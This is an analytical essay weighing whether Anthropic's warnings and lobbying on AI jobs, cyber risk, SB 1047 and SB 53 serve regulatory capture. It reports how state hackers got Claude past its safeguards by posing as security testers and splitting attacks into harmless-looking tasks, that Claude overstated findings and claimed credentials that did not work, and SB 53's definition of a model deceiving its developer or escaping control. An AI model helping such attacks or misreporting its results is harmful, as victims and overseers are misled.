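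Requiring models to pass safety tests is a fairly good response to an uncertain forecast, since a harmless model should pass. But Amodei conceded that the science of testing was in its infancy. A poor test could block safe models or let dangerous ones through. Compulsory testing would also burden the smallest developers most. Amodei named powerful open-source models as one way for bad actors to avoid the safeguards of responsible companies. Even if the biological danger were proven, Congress would still have to decide whether compulsory testing was worth these drawbacks.

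### Office jobs

Amodei gave his best-known economic forecast in an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025. As Axios put it, AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Amodei said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. American unemployment was a little over 4% at the time, so even a rise to 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work.

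Nothing like that had happened by the summer of 2026. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published a long essay on X arguing that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Fortune (2026) described his argument as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings, which Amodei had repeated in a January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

McCrory's finding counts against the fastest version of the forecast, but it doesn't settle the part about entry-level jobs. Companies can hire fewer graduates without dismissing anyone, and the national unemployment rate would barely change. If 500,000 young people who would otherwise have found office jobs were all looking for work, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the rate in a labour force of about 170 million. Evidence on hiring of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI would test that part of the forecast better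 than the overall rate does.

Amodei's forecast remains open until May 2030, when its five-year window ends, and its wording makes it hard to prove wrong. He said that AI "could" do this but gave no probability, so if unemployment is still low in 2030, he can say that he described a possibility. A forecast such as a 30% chance of 10% unemployment by 2028 would have been much more useful to a government deciding whether to prepare.

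Amodei's tone had changed by the spring of 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, wrote on 5 May that Amodei was now "changing the narrative". Amodei appeared that day at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. He may have changed his view because of the evidence. A calmer message also suits a company that sells to banks, whose staff may not welcome a product advertised as their replacement.

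The jobs forecast is weak evidence of regulatory capture, even if Amodei exaggerated. Safety tests and published protocols would not save an accountant's job, and it's hard to think of a remedy for mass unemployment that would hurt Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic. The forecast works better as advertising, because employers could infer from it that the product can do the work of many of their junior staff. A company that wanted everyone to be as frightened as possible would also be unlikely to welcome McCrory's essay.

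### The spying campaign

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it believed to be the first large cyberattack that AI had carried out mostly by itself. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into "a handful" of them.

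The attackers posed as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Their software handed the tasks to several copies of Claude, which scanned networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

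Anthropic disclosed some facts that made the attack look less impressive. Claude often overstated its findings, claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. But Anthropic also mistakenly exaggerated the attack's speed in its shorter public account, giving it as "thousands of requests per second". The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

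Security researchers objected mostly to the lack of technical detail. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted specialists who complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Anthropic also did not name the open-source hacking tools. Publishing such details was possible, since the security firm Volexity had done so a month earlier in its own report on a suspected Chinese group using language models. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that the researcher Daniel Card called Anthropic's announcement "a marketing stunt".

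Others doubted that the attack was as autonomous or as important as Anthropic claimed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could (*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Ars Technica also questioned how useful the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded.

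Beaumont's point doesn't really contradict Anthropic, which also described the tools as ordinary. The company claimed that AI had replaced most of the skilled labour, and a low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try 30 targets with a small staff. Tentler's doubt is harder to answer, because only Anthropic has the records of what Claude did, and the "80–90%" figure depends on how one counts the work.

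In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. They rated 33% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They devised the rating themselves, chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 6.5% of the account holders used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Most wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious software, so GTG-1002 was far from typical.

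Google, a competitor with its own security researchers, has provided better support for the general warning. In May 2026 it announced that it had found an attacker using a zero-day exploit (a way to attack through a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that it believed AI had helped to develop. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals planned to use it widely, but that their own mistakes probably got in the way. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) that people wrongly thought a race to find vulnerabilities with AI was about to start, when "it's already begun".

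Anthropic's prediction that criminals and spies would use AI more has therefore come true. Its description of GTG-1002 may well be accurate too, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed how much of the work Claude did.

Within days, the announcement prompted Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, to call for tougher AI regulation. LeCun replied to him on X: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes the rest of the post, in which LeCun accused those people of using "dubious studies so that open-source models are regulated out of existence".

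Although he was reportedly preparing to leave, LeCun still worked at Meta, which had released some of the best-known open-weight models. But he had held this view for years. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that in October 2023 he accused Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

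His charge does not fit the document well. Anthropic recommended that security teams use AI for defence, companies share information about threats, and developers improve their safeguards. It did not propose a law or mention open-weight models. The attackers had used Anthropic's own product, Claude, so the episode was first of all an embarrassment for the company.

Even so, others could use the case to make the argument LeCun had identified. Anthropic could watch how the attackers used Claude and then ban them, which the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot do. A legislator might conclude that open-weight models are too dangerous to allow, which would help Anthropic. That conclusion would need evidence of what attackers gain from open-weight models beyond the tools they already have, which a case involving Claude can't provide.

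### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it at first gave access only to a limited group of companies and organisations, so that they could prepare. The warning was about what the model could already do, so it had no time limit and was the easiest of Anthropic's warnings to test.

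The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published its results within a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025.

The institute also tried the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber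 capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of the model had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

These simulations were easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The independent software developer Simon Willison thought the tests supported Anthropic's claims about the model (Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*).

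The warning about capability proved correct. It is probably impossible to determine whether a general release in April would have caused serious harm, since Anthropic did not try it. Restricting one model may also have gained little time. The Decoder reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, had substantially exceeded the institute's already accelerated estimate that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months.

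Critics thought that the warning was also an advertisement. Aisle, a company that sells AI security products, claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis of software flaws. LeCun responded to Aisle by writing "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive, a telecoms news site. Aisle's claim could be true without contradicting the institute's results, because finding a flaw in code is only part of completing a 32-step attack. LeCun's charge of self-delusion implies that Anthropic believed its own warning, whereas in November he had described a deliberate plan.

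Willison's post quotes a stronger commercial argument from the writer Drew Breunig. The institute found that Mythos Preview kept improving as testers let it process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments by which developers measure and charge for a model's use). Breunig reasoned that defenders would have to use more tokens to find flaws than attackers use to exploit them. If so, a frightening model creates demand for its own tokens, which Anthropic sells. Anthropic gave up some sales by restricting access, but it gained a great deal of attention and an early relationship with important customers.

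All this could be true of an accurate warning. A company can honestly demonstrate that its product is dangerous and then sell protection against it. Anthropic's commercial interest was a good reason to want independent tests, and in this case the tests supported its warning.

The tests do not show what governments should do about such models. Limiting access keeps them from some attackers, but also from defenders who want to find the same flaws first. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreigners from using two of Anthropic's own models, Mythos 5 and Fable. Dozens of security leaders warned that the block, meant to avert a hacking crisis, could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). LeCun also opposed the block and compared it to banning the printing press, as TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*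 (2026) reported.

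## California's SB 1047 in 2024

More than a year before Sacks's post, Anthropic lobbied over SB 1047, a California AI bill, and set out what it wanted in two letters. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill with the backing of three advocacy groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The state Senate had passed it 32 to 1 before Anthropic sent the first letter in July 2024.

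### What the bill required

As of June 2024, the bill covered AI models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). No known model had yet used that much computing, according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024).

Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for instance from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure. After training, the developer had to assess the model again and could not release it if an unreasonable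 risk remained.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would review yearly certifications from developers, advise the attorney general on violations and accredit auditors. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate from one of those auditors before releasing a model. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations.

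The committee denied that this was a licensing regime, and it was technically right, because no official had to approve a model. But a compulsory certificate from a state-accredited auditor would have served partly as a licence. If Anthropic wanted the state to keep newcomers out, this was the part of the bill it had most reason to defend.

### The letter of 23 July

Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 in its current form. It wanted the state to rely on deterrence rather than prescribe precautions. Under its proposal, each large developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

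Anthropic contrasted AI developers with laptop manufacturers. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would not blame the manufacturer, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look into such misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Anthropic promised its support only if the legislature made all the changes it had requested. Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. The last column of this table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

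| Request | Anthropic's reason | Who would gain | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only against developers that lack a protocol, ignore it, lie about it or create an imminent catastrophic risk | Nobody yet knows which precautions work best | All covered developers | Mostly. Penalties for unsafe practices required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could seek court orders earlier |
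| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the protocol when judging liability | Gives developers a reason to write protocols that work | Developers with good protocols; possibly victims | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models | All covered developers | Partly. A board and an existing agency took over some powers |
| Let the state raise the compute threshold | Narrows coverage as knowledge improves | Developers just above the threshold | Partly. The agency could move it either way |
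| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Unrelated to catastrophe and might distort markets | Large developers and cloud companies | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Duplicates federal requirements | Cloud companies | No |
| Protect only whistleblowers who report false statements or breaches of the protocol, and only direct employees | Broad wording could encourage leaks and unrelated complaints | Developers, at the expense of workers | No |
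| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | A short deadline distracts the people handling the incident | All covered developers | No |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the division | The division would no longer exist | The public | Yes, with a copy to the attorney general |
| Remove mentions of perjury and criminal penalties | Not essential to the bill's aims | Company officers | Yes |

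Most of these changes would have helped OpenAI, Google and Meta as much as Anthropic, so they fit poorly with a plan to raise rivals' costs. Anthropic's request to drop the pricing rule is more awkward for it. The June bill would have required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices and barred them from unlawfully discriminating between customers. Removing that rule helped Anthropic and two of its investors, Google and Amazon, which both run large cloud businesses, and may have hurt smaller customers. Anthropic was right that prices have little to do with catastrophes, but its interests diverged from those of startups on this rule.

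The liability clause might also have given Anthropic an advantage. Under the final text, a court could consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior or superior to those for comparably powerful models. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind, so a competitor with a less thorough one could have looked worse in court. However, the comparison would have hurt Anthropic if its own policy became weaker than others. Courts also often judge negligence partly by what others in an industry do.

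### The case against the letter

Safety advocates thought Anthropic was trying to weaken its own regulation. Lovely quotes a report by the news site Vox that called the letter a major disappointment to safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome oversight. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues there were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". The post *What is up with Anthropic's public communications?* also criticised Anthropic for having joined TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill and included OpenAI and Google.

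*SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews, who grouped Anthropic with OpenAI as companies resisting a bill to regulate their products. He called this "the most classic story in all of politics", but added that their resistance did not prove the bill was good.

The substantive objection is that deterrence works badly for very large disasters. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion. It loses everything if its model causes $20 billion in damage, and no more than that if the damage is $400 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster, and compensation can't help anyone who dies. Penalties imposed for careless practices before any harm occurs don't have this weakness, because the state can set them at a level the company can pay.

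Anthropic's whistleblower proposal also had a gap. Each company would have decided what its protocol contained, and the bill would have protected employees who reported that the company was breaking it or lying about it. An engineer who thought the protocol itself was dangerously weak would have had to rely on other laws for protection.

Anthropic's position had also changed since 2023, when Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests in his Senate testimony. SB 1047 was closer to that request than Anthropic's own proposal was.

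Anthropic answered that best practice did not yet exist. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the RSP, which was less than a year old, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that if the state wrote detailed standards at that stage, it might well be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and companies would be stuck with poor methods. It also pointed out that many people feared what an agency with a vague mandate might do to startups.

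This is a good argument against officials designing the tests. It is less convincing against "reasonable assurance", which set a goal and left each developer to work out how to meet it. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio similarly said that the bill avoided imposing rigid design decisions or testing protocols. Uncertainty about best practice also doesn't explain why a company needs 15 days to report the theft of its model. The advocates' description of Anthropic's position as ordinary corporate lobbying seems fair for the deadline and the whistleblower rules.

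That description leaves out the liability Anthropic was willing to accept. A company that only wanted less regulation could have joined the opponents in asking the legislature to drop the bill.

### The amendments and the second letter

Wiener had told Lovely that he liked most of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurs entirely. The amended bill was a compromise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard.

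Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. That overstates the change, because the final text still let the attorney general seek court orders against any violation and penalties for an imminent threat to public safety. The final text also required yearly outside audits from 2026. The June version would instead have required developers, from 2028, to get an auditor's certificate before release.

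On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now roughly halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic (2024) believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". Amodei did not directly ask Newsom in the letter to sign the bill.

Amodei's doubts were mainly about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency, which had inherited some of the abolished division's powers, would issue binding rules for auditors, and auditors would have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". He thought this probably would not indirectly bring back pre-harm enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. He also worried about the attorney general's power to seek court orders and repeated the complaints about reporting deadlines, whistleblowers and checks on cloud customers. He expected these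 burdens to be manageable if officials used their powers carefully.

Safety advocates can also argue that, on Amodei's own timetable, the danger could arrive before prescriptive rules do. He warned that serious misuse could be possible in as little as one to three years, and wrote that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. He acknowledged the problem, writing that the key dilemma of AI regulation is that fast progress makes rules urgent but also makes them go out of date. He proposed adaptable regulation, with audits or liability in place of fixed instructions. He did not think publishing a plan was enough, since a company could publish a weak one and risk only public disapproval.

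### The rest of the industry

Other large developers were more hostile. Lovely, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter and that the federal government should regulate them. Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was particularly worried about open-source innovation. Meta had reason to worry, because the final bill required developers to take reasonable care to stop many modified copies of their models from causing critical harm, which is hard to do once anyone can download the model. The duty to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled.

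Andreessen Horowitz fought the bill hardest. Lovely reports that the firm claimed developers would have to certify that their models could not be used to cause harm, although the bill said that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. The firm said it was defending small startups, but it had invested in OpenAI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. The $100 million threshold also exempted startups that could not afford a training run of that size. Startups building on somebody else's open-weight model had a better reason to worry, because Meta might have stopped releasing its models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) similarly warned that the bill would deter small businesses from using open-source models to compete with larger firms.

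Opponents were already calling the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, replied that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it. That split is strong evidence against a joint plan by the largest developers, though it does not rule out a plan by Anthropic alone.

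Anthropic's requests make such a plan unlikely. An incumbent seeking protection would probably want a strong licensing body and a threshold that the state could lower to catch smaller competitors. Anthropic asked California to abolish the new regulator and to let officials raise the threshold. Of the four claims in Sacks's charge, the one about influence has the most support here, because Anthropic asked for specific changes and the legislature made several of them. But those changes reduced the state's power over all developers, including Anthropic. If they were against the public interest, they were the kind of capture that most of the policy experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared, in which companies obtain rules that are too weak.

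The letters better fit a narrower suspicion, that Anthropic stood to gain from a law requiring a protocol it already had. Amodei complained to Newsom that some companies still had none, and such a law would have burdened Anthropic little and its less careful competitors more. The advantage over OpenAI and Google would have been small, since both had similar frameworks by then. Meta was not among the examples Anthropic gave, and its open-weight models would have made compliance harder. But the duty of care over modified copies came from the original bill, and Anthropic did not ask California to make it stricter in either letter.

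Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, made the best contemporary case that the process favoured big companies. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed designed to appease "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for universities and open-source developers. His complaint about whom the legislature listened to is fair, although the amendments also relaxed the rules for any open-source developer large enough to be covered by the bill.

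### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 29 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the coverage threshold. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

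Governor Newsom rejected OpenAI's view that California should leave the matter to Washington. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that it must adopt safety protocols.

Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* said that nobody in the debate had wanted stricter rules for small models, and that opponents had feared them. Its sources suspected that wealthy technology investors had influenced him, especially Ron Conway, a major donor to Newsom. They also named Reid Hoffman, who would defend Anthropic against Sacks a year later. They had no direct evidence that any of these men had changed Newsom's mind, but his stated reason is odd, because extending the bill to small models would have imposed its costs on the startups and researchers that its opponents said they were protecting.

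Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the bill that Anthropic endorsed.

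## California's SB 53 and the fight over banning state AI laws

While Wiener worked on his second bill, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's 2025 tax bill. It would have suspended laws that dozens of states had recently passed and prevented California from enforcing SB 53.

Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times article in June. As CNA reported, he called it "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The standard would require developers of powerful models to adopt policies for testing them, publish their plans for handling national security and other risks, and disclose before each release what they had done to make the model safe. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic already did this and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might have less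 reason to be open as their models grew more powerful.

Amodei was therefore asking Congress for a rule that would burden Anthropic and its two largest rivals very little, rather than defending state regulation for its own sake.

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. State attorneys general from both parties had also opposed it, and the margin makes it hard to credit any one opponent with the result.

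### The executive order and what came of it

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again, this time without Congress, by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated reason was that fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups".

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The president's special adviser on AI, then Sacks, would help choose which laws to challenge and help draft a federal law to replace them. The draft had to leave in place state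 laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI.

A year later the order had produced few legal results. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the White House published a framework for legislation in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. Neither document is a statute. The order's supporters could point to Colorado, which in May replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination with a milder one after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled.

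Congress took up the question again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which is most of what SB 53 covers.

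The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan then proposed to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors from both parties who defended state authority still wanted Washington to oversee national and international risks, with the states governing how people use AI. Anthropic's stated preference for a federal standard on catastrophic risk is fairly close to the governors' position.

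### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

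| Duty | No model above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Above 10^26, revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report on each new model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | No | Yes | Yes |
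| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for new models | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous reporting channel | No | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | No | Yes |

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve an AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

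In its framework, a large developer must describe how it tests for such risks, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. If the developer changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law sets no minimum standard for any of this, so a company can write a weak framework, follow it and be in full compliance. Since the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer might advise making fewer firm promises.

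SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This duty is narrower than it sounds, because the theft of a model counts only if someone is hurt as a result. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it.

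### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after its last major amendments. It said the requirements would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure, while a law would create a level playing field.

That is an openly competitive argument, and an accuser looking for Anthropic's commercial interest in SB 53 can find it there.

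Anthropic wanted the law to go further in some respects. It called the 10^26 threshold an acceptable start but noted that some powerful models might fall below it. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The bill's history is consistent with Amodei's later claim that Anthropic proposed an early version of the small-company exemption. In early July the bill had only a compute threshold. The July edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes an amendment that added a revenue limit of $100 million to avoid burdening startups. The September amendments raised the limit to $500 million. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition", so the company evidently expected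 the accusation.

SB 53 is much closer to what Anthropic had requested in 2024 than SB 1047 was. It creates no new regulator, lets each developer write its own plan, and allows 15 days for most incident reports. The September amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and Anthropic had asked in 2024 for protections that covered only direct employees.

This resemblance is not good evidence that Anthropic obtained the changes. The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), says the amendments were meant to address the concerns of opponents, who were mostly trade groups. The same amendments dropped compulsory outside audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. KQED links to a Politico report on the changes, and the report's web address mentions apparent input from OpenAI and others. The law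 does not include Anthropic's main idea from 2024, that courts should weigh the quality of a developer's plan after a catastrophe.

Safety advocates can fairly criticize Anthropic for endorsing SB 53, which adds a fine for companies that break their published plans but does little about weak plans. Amodei himself had told Newsom in 2024 that publishing a plan was not enough.

### Does the law keep competitors out?

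SB 53 creates no register of the companies it covers, and developers seldom publish how much computing they use. There were probably fewer than ten large developers in September 2025. Besides Anthropic, the likely ones were OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which could easily afford to comply.

Anthropic may have been below the revenue limit on the day Newsom signed. The law counts revenue booked in the previous calendar year, and a run rate of $1 billion at the start of 2025 doesn't prove that Anthropic booked $500 million during 2024. But if its run rate stayed at or above $1 billion for the first nine months of 2025, as Amodei's figures imply, it booked at least $750 million in that period, which put it over the limit and in the top tier for 2026.

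Publishing the framework and model reports added little to what most of the large developers already did. Anthropic said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already did something similar. The new work was mostly in the confidential summaries for the state, the incident reports and the anonymous channel for staff. More importantly, the attorney general could now enforce what had been a voluntary promise.

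The fines are too small to drive any company out of the market. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of $500 million in revenue, and about 0.014% of the $7 billion run rate Anthropic reported in October 2025. Even fines for several broken promises would have little financial effect, though the publicity would probably concern a company more.

A startup that builds products on someone else's model has no obligations under SB 53 unless its own training reaches 10^26 operations. If a rented AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million.

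A startup that spent this much but had less than $500 million in revenue would owe the duties in the middle column of the table. Its model report would have to give the startup's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A company that can pay for the training run can afford this report, since the information could go in the documentation that developers usually publish. If the startup failed to publish the report, the law's $1 million penalty would not apply.

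SB 53 also burdens open-weight developers less than SB 1047 would have. It does not require them to control modified copies of their models or to be able to shut a model down. The security section of the framework covers only the parameters of unreleased models, so developers can still publish them.

Some of the bill's opponents wanted it to cover more small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet jointly argued that the law should apply based on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Their argument has some merit on safety grounds. But their change would have put more duties on startups, and Anthropic had supported exempting them. If a competitor can match Anthropic's models with much less computing, SB 53 gives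 that competitor an advantage.

On these numbers, SB 53 is a weak barrier to entry. At most, it favours Anthropic over large developers that had not been taking the precautions Anthropic already took.

### The case for worrying anyway

A better objection than SB 53's own costs is the effect of many states passing such laws. CCIA, a tech trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its head, Matt Schruers, argued at a December 2026 debate that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and may lead some services to leave a state (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

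Schruers is right about the direction of the effect. Complying with each state's law separately is largely a fixed cost, so a patchwork of state laws would hurt Anthropic's mid-sized competitors more than it would hurt Anthropic.

The size of the effect depends on how much the laws differ. If ten states accept the same framework and the same reports, a company only has to write them once. SB 53 limits some duplication by barring Californian cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, and by letting the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard. CCIA's count of 131 laws covers AI legislation of every kind. Schruers's own example of a conflict was unrelated to SB 53 and concerned online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to carry them out.

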